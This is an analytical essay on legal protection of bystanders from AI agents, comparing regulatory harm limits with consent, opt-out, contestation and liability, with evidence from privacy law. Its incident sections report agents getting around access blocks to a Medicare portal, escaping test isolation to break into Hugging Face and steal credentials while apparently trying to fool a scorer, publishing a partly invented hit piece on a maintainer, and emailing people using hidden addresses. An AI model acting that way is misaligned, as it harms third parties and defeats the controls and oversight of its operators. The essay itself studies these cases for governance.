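# Regulatory harm limits and individual self-protection tools in the governance of AI agents

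## Two ways to protect people from AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as sending messages, changing records or buying things, with little step-by-step supervision. The law can protect people from harm caused by AI agents in two broad ways. It can empower a public institution to limit the harm, for instance by setting a maximum level of risk or ordering a product off the market. It can also let individuals protect themselves by giving them the right to be asked first, to object or to challenge the outcome. Legislators have had to choose between these approaches, or combine them, in fields such as data protection, pollution and road accidents. AI agents make the choice harder because their actions often affect people who never chose to deal with them.

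AI agents are already widely used. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documents 30 of the most widely deployed products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that plan and adapt across long sequences of actions, using outside tools, while people check on them only occasionally. It opens with an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money. A later version, at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The organisations that bore these losses had agreed to the experiment, but agents will also cause losses for people who never agreed to take part.

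### The people around an agent

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, which is called a frontier model if it is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work or offers it to users, and it may also be the developer. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. A bystander is someone affected by the agent's actions who neither used it nor agreed to deal with it. Statutes divide these roles a little differently. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, on providers of AI systems (often built on such models), and on deployers, meaning whoever uses a system under their own authority.

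In a hypothetical case, Daniel asks his agent to move his skin clinic appointment to Thursday, which is full. The agent has a login to the clinic's booking system that gives it access to far more than Daniel's own booking. It cancels the Thursday appointment of another patient, Rosa, and gives Daniel her slot. It then sends him a confirmation with Rosa's record attached, including her name, phone number and reason for visiting. Rosa has never heard of the agent. She learns about the cancellation when she arrives on Thursday, and she may never learn that Daniel received her record.

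Daniel is the user and Rosa is the bystander. The company that sells the assistant is the deployer, and the laboratory that trained its model is the developer. The clinic keeps the records and its system accepted the login, but it does not run the agent. What happened to Rosa is a spillover, an effect of one person's choice on someone who had no part in it. Economists call this an externality.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) mention a similar case, in which a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel. They reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which functions a reader could find in each. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 documents. Only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not a running agent. The sample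 favoured technically detailed documents, a single coder classified them, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. The counts therefore measure what outsiders, including Rosa, can see.

### Harm limits and self-protection tools

A harm limit is a binding ceiling on risk or damage, or a power to stop a product. A public institution holds this limit or power and owes its protection to everyone. A self-protection tool is a legal right or technical means that protects a person only if that person uses it. Each category includes several measures, which differ in who must act for the protection to work, when, and with what information.

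A consent right forbids an act unless the affected person agrees first. The best-known version is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of the person's wishes (quoted in Bietti, *The Discourse of Control and Consent over Data*). An opt-out allows the act until the affected person objects. Contestation means challenging a decision or action after the fact and obtaining review, correction or repair. Licensing keeps a product off the market until an institution has approved it. A recall is an order to withdraw or repair a product already in use. Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and it is strict if it does not depend on proof of carelessness.

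| Tool | Who must act | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent right | Whoever wants to act must ask; the affected person must answer | Before the act | Who will be affected, and what the act involves |
| Opt-out | The affected person | Before the act, or before the next one | That the practice exists, and where to object |
| Contestation | The affected person, then a reviewer | After the act | That an agent acted, what it did, and who answers for it |
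| Licensing | A public institution, with evidence from the applicant | Before release | How the product could fail, and how badly |
| Recall | A public institution | After release | Which product is failing, and who runs it |
| Liability | The injured person, then a court | After the harm | Who caused the harm and what it cost; also who was careless, unless liability is strict |

Two rows need a qualification. A consent right formally protects people who say nothing, because the act is forbidden unless they agree. But if someone goes ahead anyway, the affected person usually has to notice and complain. Liability belongs partly to both families. It is a self-protection tool because an injured person must bring the claim, but the prospect of paying may also make a company more careful towards people who would never sue.

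That second effect depends on four factors that Shavell (1983) identified in an economic analysis, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. An injurer who cannot pay full damages, whom lawyers call judgment-proof, has less reason to take care. Regulators, however, often know too little about the risk. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

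### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) offers an older legal framework for this problem. It starts from the entitlement, meaning the law's decision about who prevails when interests conflict, such as those of a factory that wants to pollute and a neighbour who wants clean air. The state must then decide how to protect the winner. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay an amount that a state body sets. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The same house can fall under all three rules. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, the government may take the house for public use if it pays, and a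 sale by an owner who was drunk does not count.

A consent right is a property rule, while a liability rule works through damages. Property rules let people refuse whatever they dislike, but they can also block a sale that would benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a tract of land with 1,000 owners, who each value their parcel at $8,000, for a total of $8 million. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would each pay $100 to turn the tract into a park, or $10 million in all. Everyone could gain from the sale, but each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus. If enough owners demand more than $10,000, the total passes $10 million and the sale fails. A liability rule prevents holdouts by letting the town take the land at an official price. That price may be wrong, because a court cannot easily tell whether an owner who asks for $12,000 is bluffing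 or really values the parcel that much.

Accident law relies largely on damages because, under a pure property rule, drivers would have to bargain in advance with everyone they might injure, and most driving would stop.

Inalienability has a different justification, which directly concerns bystanders. Suppose a landowner sells to a polluter. Both are satisfied, but the neighbours have to breathe dirtier air. The neighbours could in theory pool their money and pay the owner not to sell, but there are many of them and each would rather let the others pay. Calabresi and Melamed argue that if the harm to the neighbours clearly exceeds the gain from the sale, the most efficient solution is to forbid it. Daniel and the company behind his assistant are in a similar position to the landowner and the polluter. They can agree on any terms they like, and those terms will harm Rosa more than they harm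 either of them.

Harm limits fit this scheme only in part. Calabresi and Melamed write that inalienability rules can limit pollution levels, and a ceiling on what agents may do resembles such a rule because no contract can waive it. However, their example of a collective cap is a ban on cars above a certain horsepower, and they treat that ban as a choice about who initially holds which entitlement. Nobody has the right to drive such a car, so there is no such right to protect. In a note, they also set aside the question of which institutions and procedures suit which decisions. That is most of the question for a harm limit, since a ceiling does little unless somebody measures and enforces it. *A Broader View of the Cathedral* (Calabresi, 2014) gives a simpler classification that has a place for harm limits. Contract shifts entitlements by agreement, regulation and criminal law shift them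 by collective command, and liability leaves the decision to private parties at a price the community sets.

Opt-outs also fit awkwardly. The closest match is a rule that Calabresi and Melamed added to the usual list for pollution, under which the neighbour may stop the factory but must compensate it. An opt-out works like that rule, but with no compensation.

### The clinic case under each regime

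A consent right would have required Rosa's agreement before the agent touched her slot, and again before it sent her record to anyone. Daniel's agreement covers only what is his. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of 30 experts left open whose consent governs when an agent affects bystanders who never interacted with it. Calabresi and Melamed contrast the driver, who does not know whom the car might hit, with the thief, who knows the victim and could have made an offer. The agent was in the driver's position when Daniel handed over the task, because nobody could have named Rosa then. It was in the thief's position once it reached the Thursday slot, because her name was on the booking. A deployer could therefore have built the agent to stop there and send her a request through the clinic, leaving the slot hers if she did not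 reply.

With an opt-out, Rosa herself would have had to act, and much earlier. Before Thursday, she would have had to learn that the clinic's system accepted agents, find out where to object, and object. The clinic and the deployer would then have had to honour her objection. If she had done nothing, the cancellation would have been permitted.

Contestation begins after the harm has happened. Rosa would have to complain, and the clinic or the deployer would have to review what happened and put it right. If she had heard of the cancellation on Tuesday, she might have got the slot back, but nobody can unsend the record. She would also need to know that an agent was involved and whose it was, and even the clinic might not be able to tell her. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with millions of queries an hour.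 The company can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it.

Under liability rules, Rosa would have to do the same detective work and then sue. She would have to decide whether to sue the deployer, the developer, the clinic or Daniel. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a single agent may combine a model, plug-ins and other components from different parties, and that someone else may hold the logs needed to reconstruct an error. Unless liability were strict, she would also have to prove carelessness. A court would then have to value a missed appointment and a stranger learning of her skin complaint, and the damages might well be less than the cost of the suit.

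Under licensing, Rosa would not have had to do anything. Before the assistant went on sale, an authority would have required the deployer to show, for instance, that the agent could not cancel bookings in other people's names, or that it paused for a check before any cancellation. But this depends on foreseeing the risk, and Gardhouse and colleagues observe that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once the model is inside a particular agent with particular tools. A broadly worded limit, such as a ban on changing any third party's records without a check, would have covered the clinic case even if no one had foreseen it.

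A recall would have come too late for Rosa, but it would have protected later patients. After the first reports, an authority could order the deployer to switch off the cancelling function everywhere. Those reports would most likely come from patients who noticed that something was wrong and complained. An authority with the power to stop a product may therefore depend for information on the same people it is meant to relieve of the work of protecting themselves.

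### Where the evidence comes from

Privacy law has relied mainly on individual rights, which are self-protection tools, so its long record is a test of how much protection people get when they have to claim it themselves. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove traces these rights from the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 to the eight rights in the GDPR, including the rights to object and to contest automated decisions. Solove concludes that such rights can play only a supporting role.

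The evidence on harm limits comes from product safety law, which moved towards standards that institutions set and enforce on behalf of every buyer. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the drafters of the AI Act modelled its conformity assessment on existing EU product safety legislation. The assessment checks a system against set requirements before it goes on the market.

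## Who is a bystander to an AI agent

Rosa is clearly a bystander because she neither used Daniel's agent nor agreed to deal with it. But whether someone is a bystander depends on the particular effect, so the same person can be both a user and a bystander. Daniel is the user of his own agent, but if another patient's agent takes his new slot, he is a bystander to that agent. Companies and public bodies can be bystanders too, since agents can damage their systems or take their data.

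A bystander is easy to distinguish from the user, who set the task, but harder to distinguish from the person a decision is about. Suppose a bank has an agent assess loan applications. The applicant did not choose the agent, but she approached the bank, is waiting for an answer and knows who will give it. A right to contest automated decisions, like the one in the GDPR, suits her position well. But nobody made a decision about Rosa, whose appointment was just in the way. If the bank's agent also looks up the applicant's brother because he shares her address, he is a bystander, like Rosa.

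Someone whom an agent contacts at least knows that something is happening. A restaurant employee who answers an agent's call, for example, starts out as a bystander. If he learns that the caller is an agent and takes the booking anyway, he has agreed to deal with it, but only for the booking. He has not agreed to let it record his voice or post a review that names him.

The widest group is the public exposed to a statistical risk. If a booking agent wrongly cancels one appointment in 10,000, every patient at every clinic it can reach runs a small risk. A patient becomes a bystander when the agent's action affects her or something she owns or relies on. Before then, a right that one particular person must exercise is of little use, because nobody knows whose appointment the agent will cancel.

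### Four tests

Whether a bystander could have protected herself depends on the answers to four questions:

- Did she have notice that an agent was about to affect her, or at least learn of it soon afterwards?
- Was there a moment at which a refusal would have prevented the harm?
- Could she identify a party with the power to stop the agent or repair the damage?
- Could she trace the harm to a particular agent, using evidence within her reach?

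To use consent rights and opt-outs, people mainly need early notice and a chance to refuse, while contestation and liability claims require someone to address and a traceable harm. A legislature can grant any of these rights and still leave people unable to use them, so the tests concern the facts of a case rather than the applicable law.

### Emails from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage leaves a group of AI agents running for hours a day with a shared goal. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' own record, reproduces the instruction they gave ten agents on 22 December 2025 to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to software developers and educators who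 had not asked for them.

The day-by-day story on that page is an AI-generated summary with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. According to the summary, one agent had logged 157 acts by Christmas Day, and another had found a way to get email addresses that developers had hidden from their public profiles. Two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained; van Rossum replied only "Stop." On 26 December the organisers barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not written to them first.

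Rob Pike, another prominent programmer, received one of the emails on Christmas Day and was furious. The software developer Simon Willison traced it to AI Village. In Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*, Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, concedes that Pike had "a strong negative experience" but defends the value of watching what agents do with open-ended goals.

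The harm was small, mostly wasted time and irritation, and the recipients did fairly well on the tests. The email was both the harm and the notice of it, so they could trace it easily. They could also find a responsible organisation, though Willison had to do some digging. They had no chance to refuse the first message, because the organisers' instruction asked for the recipient's approval only after the act. Refusing further messages did work, and it also protected people who hadn't complained, because the organisers responded with a general ban when they could have just taken two names off a list.

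### The matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh was able to refuse an agent, but his refusal led to the harm. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The maintainers require a human to take responsibility for any new code and show that they understand it. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change. Willison (2026), an outside observer, describes the change as a minor speed improvement, clearly AI-generated, for a task labelled as a good first issue. Shambaugh closed the request.

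The agent then published a blog post with Shambaugh's name in the title. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he recounts that the agent had searched his past contributions and the web for material about him. The post mixed what the agent found with invented details and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent later apologised, but kept proposing changes to other projects.

Shambaugh could not see who was behind the agent's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could switch it off. He wrote that finding the computer was impossible in practice, and publicly asked whoever had set up the agent to get in touch. In a later post, he reported that the operator had come forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator had rotated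 between several AI models, which makes it hard to tell which company's model wrote the agent's post. The Decoder also reports that the operator called the project a social experiment, denied having ordered the post or read it before it appeared, and apologised.

The claim that the agent acted on its own therefore rests partly on the word of someone nobody can question. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent and notes that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. The uncertainty is itself a problem for Shambaugh, who could not tell whether he was dealing with a malicious person or a negligent one.

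Shambaugh handled the code proposal as part of his work, so he was hardly a bystander to it, but he was a bystander to the post about him. He had no warning of the post and no chance to refuse it, and closing a code request did not mean he agreed to be the subject of an article. The post is easy to trace to the account, though its later effects may be hard to trace. Shambaugh wonders what would happen if a future employer asked ChatGPT to review his application and the system found the post; he could lose the job without learning why.

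### The Medicare data portal

In the Australian case, the affected agency received no notice for 83 days. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team used an internal model to research public spending on medicine. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent got around repeated blocks and entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server of Services Australia, the agency in charge.

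Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace the delay in reporting the breach. It dates the breach to the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

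The blocks were a kind of refusal and were in place before the agent arrived, but they did not stop it. Services Australia had nobody to contact about the intrusion until OpenAI emailed it, and the timeline shows no investigation by the agency before then. The agency could trace the intrusion because OpenAI, the company responsible, had searched its own records and eventually reported what it found.

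At the press conference, a journalist asked how many of Australia's 27 million people the breach had affected. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that there was no evidence it had affected any individuals. The portal held non-sensitive statistics, and OpenAI said in an email quoted by Information Age that there was no sign the model had reached patient records or personal information. The investigation was still under way, but on this evidence Services Australia was a bystander and the 27 million people were part of an exposed public.

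### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had unintentionally included some tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intruder within days but did not know whose it was.

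Two researchers from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions to steal. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face because it might hold something useful for a test in which Hugging Face had no part.

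OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI has nevertheless accepted the count of attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

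Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had shut the intruder out and analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions. It still did not know which model had carried them out. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

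On 19 July an alert about other agent activity led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the break-in on 21 July. Establishing that link required both Hugging Face's record of the damage and OpenAI's record of the agents.

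OpenAI also had earlier signs of trouble. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. The responders took the server offline and added restrictions, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Hugging Face could not see those signals and could refuse the agents access only through its own security.

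### The people one step further away

Hugging Face and Services Australia have security staff, and OpenAI contacted both directly. People whose data such organisations hold, or who use their services, are in a weaker position because they depend on two disclosures, one from the agent's operator to the organisation and one from the organisation to them. Either disclosure can come late or leave them out.

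At Hugging Face, the bystanders included account holders. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. Agents later took rows from private datasets, put some private data into public repositories, and downloaded a 731 MB private file from one user's account. Agents in other OpenAI research runs had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though OpenAI has no evidence that those runs were connected to the July attack.

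An account holder who knew that a credential was exposed could have cancelled it in minutes. In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. The company was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data, and promised to contact affected parties as required. The advice was sensible, but it came after the attack and helped only users who followed it.

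Sometimes an attack directly affects an organisation's customer but not the organisation itself. One agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said that its platform was not compromised. On another service, which OpenAI does not name, agents used one user's account for storage from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence that the service was affected beyond that account.

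The matplotlib case also put everyone who relies on the library at risk. If the post had pressured a maintainer into accepting bad code, these users would have received it in an ordinary update. Shambaugh did not give in, so they remained an exposed public and never became bystanders. Most of them had no reason to know about the pressure on him.

### A selected sample

These four incidents are a selected sample of what agents have done to outsiders, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents cause harm. They became public because OpenAI went back through its own records, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and Shambaugh and Pike have an audience. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically.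 Even with a complete log, calculating a rate of harm would also require the number of agent runs that harmed nobody.

The two OpenAI cases also differ from ordinary use because the company was developer, deployer and user at once, and the agents ran without the protections of its public products. In tests after the break-in, OpenAI found that its production set-up could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The sample may therefore overstate the danger that typical products pose to bystanders. It also probably misses people like Rosa, who find an appointment gone and blame the clinic.

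The table applies the four tests to each affected party. The last column lists the tools that party could have used, given the facts and assuming the law granted them. No row includes a consent right because nobody asked any of the parties in advance.

| Affected party | Notice | Moment to refuse | Party to address | Traceable harm | Self-protection tools available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients of AI Village emails | On opening the email | Only before the next email | Sage, after some searching | Yes | Opt-out from further emails; contestation |
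| Shambaugh | Of the code request, but not of the post | For the code, but not for the post | The agent's account; later an anonymous operator | To the account, but not to a named person | Contestation, with no known person to compel; no practical liability claim |
| Services Australia | 83 days after the breach | Automated blocks, which the agent got around | OpenAI, from 10 September | Yes, through OpenAI's records | Contestation and a liability claim, from September |
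| The Australian public | 24 September, from the press conference | None | Services Australia and OpenAI | No evidence of harm to individuals | None, without a harm to contest |
| Hugging Face | Within days of the intrusion | None beyond its own security | OpenAI, from 20 July | Yes, once both companies compared records | Technical defences; contestation and a liability claim, from 20 July |
| Hugging Face users whose credentials or data the agents took | General advice on 16 July | Only by cancelling an exposed credential in time | Hugging Face; OpenAI from 21 July | Only through the two companies' records | Replacing credentials; contestation and a liability claim, if someone tells them what the agents took |

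## Consent and what it can cover

A law could require whoever runs an agent to ask permission first from the people it will affect. How much this would help depends on what makes consent valid, whether people can meet those conditions in practice, and whose interests one person's consent can cover.

### The conditions of valid consent

Consent makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase that it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". An agreement has this effect only if the person has the relevant information, understands it well enough to judge the risks, is free to refuse, and agrees to something specific.

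The GDPR writes most of this into law. Its definition of consent also calls for a statement or "a clear affirmative action", and *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) sets out the consequences. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and regulators expect refusing to be as easy as accepting. A company must ask before it collects the data, ask separately for each purpose and name every organisation that will process the data. It must also be able to prove that each person agreed. The definition does not mention understanding, and although the company must supply clear information, it need not check whether anyone understood it.

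Consent is also only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier finding that practitioners often rely on another ground to use data they already hold. A company whose agent had handled Rosa's record might well do the same.

The usual American approach is weaker. A company posts a privacy notice and treats continued use of the service as consent, which is effectively an opt-out.

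### The time it takes to be informed

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated how long it would take Americans to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit, and what that time was worth. The policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated from audience data that an American internet user visited about 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which Solove repeats, but the calculation gives 244.) McDonald and Cranor valued time at work at twice the average wage and leisure at a quarter of it. At those rates, the reading would have cost the country $781 billion a year, while all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion.

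The number of sites is the least certain input, because it was extrapolated from weekly and monthly figures. But even if the true number were half as large, people would still need 20 minutes a day to read privacy policies. Skimming would still take 154 hours a year, since participants in an online test needed about six minutes to find one simple fact in a policy.

Policies have since become longer. Solove cites an analysis of 50,000 policies that found an average increase of more than 4,000 words over 25 years. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews recent research that still finds them vague and hard to read.

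### Cookie banners

Cookie banners provide evidence on the other conditions. EU law requires websites to get consent before they store tracking files, called cookies, on a visitor's device, so hundreds of millions of people have practice giving or refusing consent.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) report three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. In one, some visitors saw a banner that listed categories of cookies beside empty boxes, and others saw the same banner with the boxes already ticked. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes were empty and 83.55% when they were ticked. These percentages leave out the many people who ignored the banner. Of everyone who saw ticked boxes, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted all the cookies. Records that Cookiebot, a banner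 supplier, gave the researchers show a similar gap across about 3 million choices on 2,000 websites, with 5.6% accepting when the boxes were empty and 98.8% when they were ticked.

People's wishes about tracking can hardly depend on who ticked the box, so many of these clicks are poor evidence of what the visitors wanted. Some visitors also doubted they were free to refuse. Of the 94 people who answered a survey question about what happens when you decline, 28 expected to lose access to the site. The researchers did not ask visitors to consent to the experiment itself, because they expected most to ignore the request.

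Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent tools. They applied three minimum tests: consent required a positive act, rejecting everything was as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box was ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three. Half had no "reject all" button. Among the sites that listed their outside partners, the median number was 315.

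In one experiment, 40 people in the United States, mostly students, saw different consent banners in their browsers over several days or weeks. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The GDPR requires consent to be specific, but participants agreed to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers.

Enforcement has improved cookie banners somewhat. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) tracked 2,400 websites for nine months. After enforcement actions, the share with a "reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8. But compliance started low. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which only 15% of banners met minimum standards and another in which 72.2% of websites broke at least one GDPR rule. Refusing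 may also achieve little, since studies reviewed in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) found that many sites keep collecting data even after a clear refusal. People are also tired of being asked for consent. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 76% said that cookie banners annoyed them.

All of this evidence concerns users, who at least chose to visit the website and saw a request. Bystanders have neither advantage.

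### Solove's case against privacy self-management

Good design would not remove the obstacles that Solove (2013) describes in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. A person deals with too many organisations to manage her privacy with each. Many harms also come from combining pieces of data that she gave to different organisations at different times. A pharmacy purchase, a gym cancellation and a week of location data may each seem harmless, but together they can reveal an illness. She has to decide about each piece separately, without knowing what it will be combined with.

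When people are asked for consent more often, they pay less attention to each request. Shorter notices are easier to read but leave out details that matter. In *Murky Consent*, Solove therefore gives up on making consent meaningful in most cases and proposes to give it less legal force. A person who agreed would give the company only a weak licence to use her data, and the law could treat that licence as invalid. The company would also owe her four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect her reasonable expectations, to be loyal to her, and to avoid unreasonable risk. The last duty comes close to a harm limit, since it restricts the company even after she has agreed.

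Solove wants to keep some role for consent, because overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalistic. Some people are happy to trade their data for discounts, or want an app to track their location. People make most decisions with incomplete information, in a hurry or under some pressure. If the law voided every choice with one of those flaws, people would have few choices left. Solove accepts that the state may ban dangerous drugs and products, but regards such bans as exceptions.

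The objection that harm limits are paternalistic is strong when the person who chooses also bears the consequences. If Daniel wants to give an assistant his entire medical history to save himself a few phone calls, a regulator who forbids it is overruling him for his own benefit. But a rule that stops the assistant from sending him Rosa's medical record protects Rosa, and Daniel has no right to make that decision for her.

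### One person's consent and another person's data

Consenting means giving up a claim, and normally only the person who holds the claim can do that. The law does let some people consent for others. California's privacy law, for example, requires a parent to consent for a child under 13. But a parent is responsible for the child, and Daniel has no comparable responsibility for Rosa.

Data complicates this principle, because one person's disclosure can expose someone who never disclosed the same information. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority". In their example, the American retailer Target knew from its baby shower registry that certain customers were pregnant. Its analysts identified what those customers tended to buy, then searched for the same pattern in everyone else's purchases. A woman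 who had told Target nothing about a pregnancy could still receive a high pregnancy score. Refusing consent protects people less when those who do consent closely resemble the whole population.

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue that such spillovers also lower the price of data. Their simplest model has one platform and two people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the platform wants to predict the disease risk of two siblings, Ana and Ben, and that full knowledge of either sibling's risk is worth $100 to it. Ana would give up her privacy for $50, but Ben would want $200. If their risks were unrelated, the platform would buy only Ana's data. That would be the best outcome overall, because Ben values his privacy more than the platform values his data.

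Now suppose that the traits have a correlation of 0.9. Knowing one sibling's trait then removes 0.9², or 81%, of the uncertainty about the other's. (The model measures uncertainty by the mean squared error of the platform's estimate.) The sale proceeds as follows:

1. Ana's data reveals everything about her and 81% of what there is to know about Ben. Ben has lost privacy worth 0.81 × $200 = $162 to him without agreeing to anything.
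2. If Ben sells too, he gives up only the remaining 19%. He will therefore accept 0.19 × $200 = $38.
3. Ben's data exposes Ana in the same way. If she expects him to sell, she will accept 0.19 × $50 = $9.50.
4. The platform buys from both. It pays $47.50 for information worth $200, a profit of $152.50. Buying from Ana alone would have earned it $131.

Ben has now sold something he values at $200 for $38. Ana is $40.50 worse off. Together the siblings lose $202.50 and the platform gains $152.50, so the trade destroys $50 of value, even though each sibling knowingly agreed to sell.

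In the full model, each person's data is a noisy signal of the trait, and the price becomes

p = v(σ² − L)² / (σ² + 1 − L)

Here v is the value the person places on privacy, σ² is the initial uncertainty about the trait, and L is how much other people's data has already revealed. The price falls as L rises, but the noise weakens this effect. With a correlation of 0.9 and σ² equal to 1, the second person's price falls by 56%, compared with 81% in the simple version.

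Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a market for personal data is efficient if the data of people who care greatly about privacy is uncorrelated with everyone else's. If it is correlated, the market can do so much damage that closing it would leave society better off, and competition between platforms does not solve the problem. These results depend on how highly some people value their privacy, which is hard to measure. If everyone valued their privacy less than the platform valued their data, selling the data would be efficient, although the platform would take more of the gain.

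The model weakens the common argument that people who give their data away for little or nothing cannot care much about privacy. An observer who saw only Ben's price of $38 would badly underestimate how much he cares. The model also reverses the holdout problem in Calabresi and Melamed's park example, where a few landowners could block the sale, because Ben loses 81% of his privacy even if he holds out indefinitely.

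### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The clinic case is simpler than Ben's, because the agent took Rosa's own record. A consent right could cover her if it belonged to anyone affected, customer or not, and if violating it were expensive. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 meets both conditions. A private company needs a person's written release before it collects her fingerprint, a scan of her face or a similar identifier. Otherwise, she can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint the theme park company Six Flags had taken for a season pass. US federal law on automated phone calls also combines consent with fixed damages.

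Facebook had scanned faces in photos to suggest people for its users to tag. It settled a class action under the Illinois law for $650 million, and a federal judge approved the deal in 2021. Later that year the company shut the system down and announced that it would delete more than a billion face templates.

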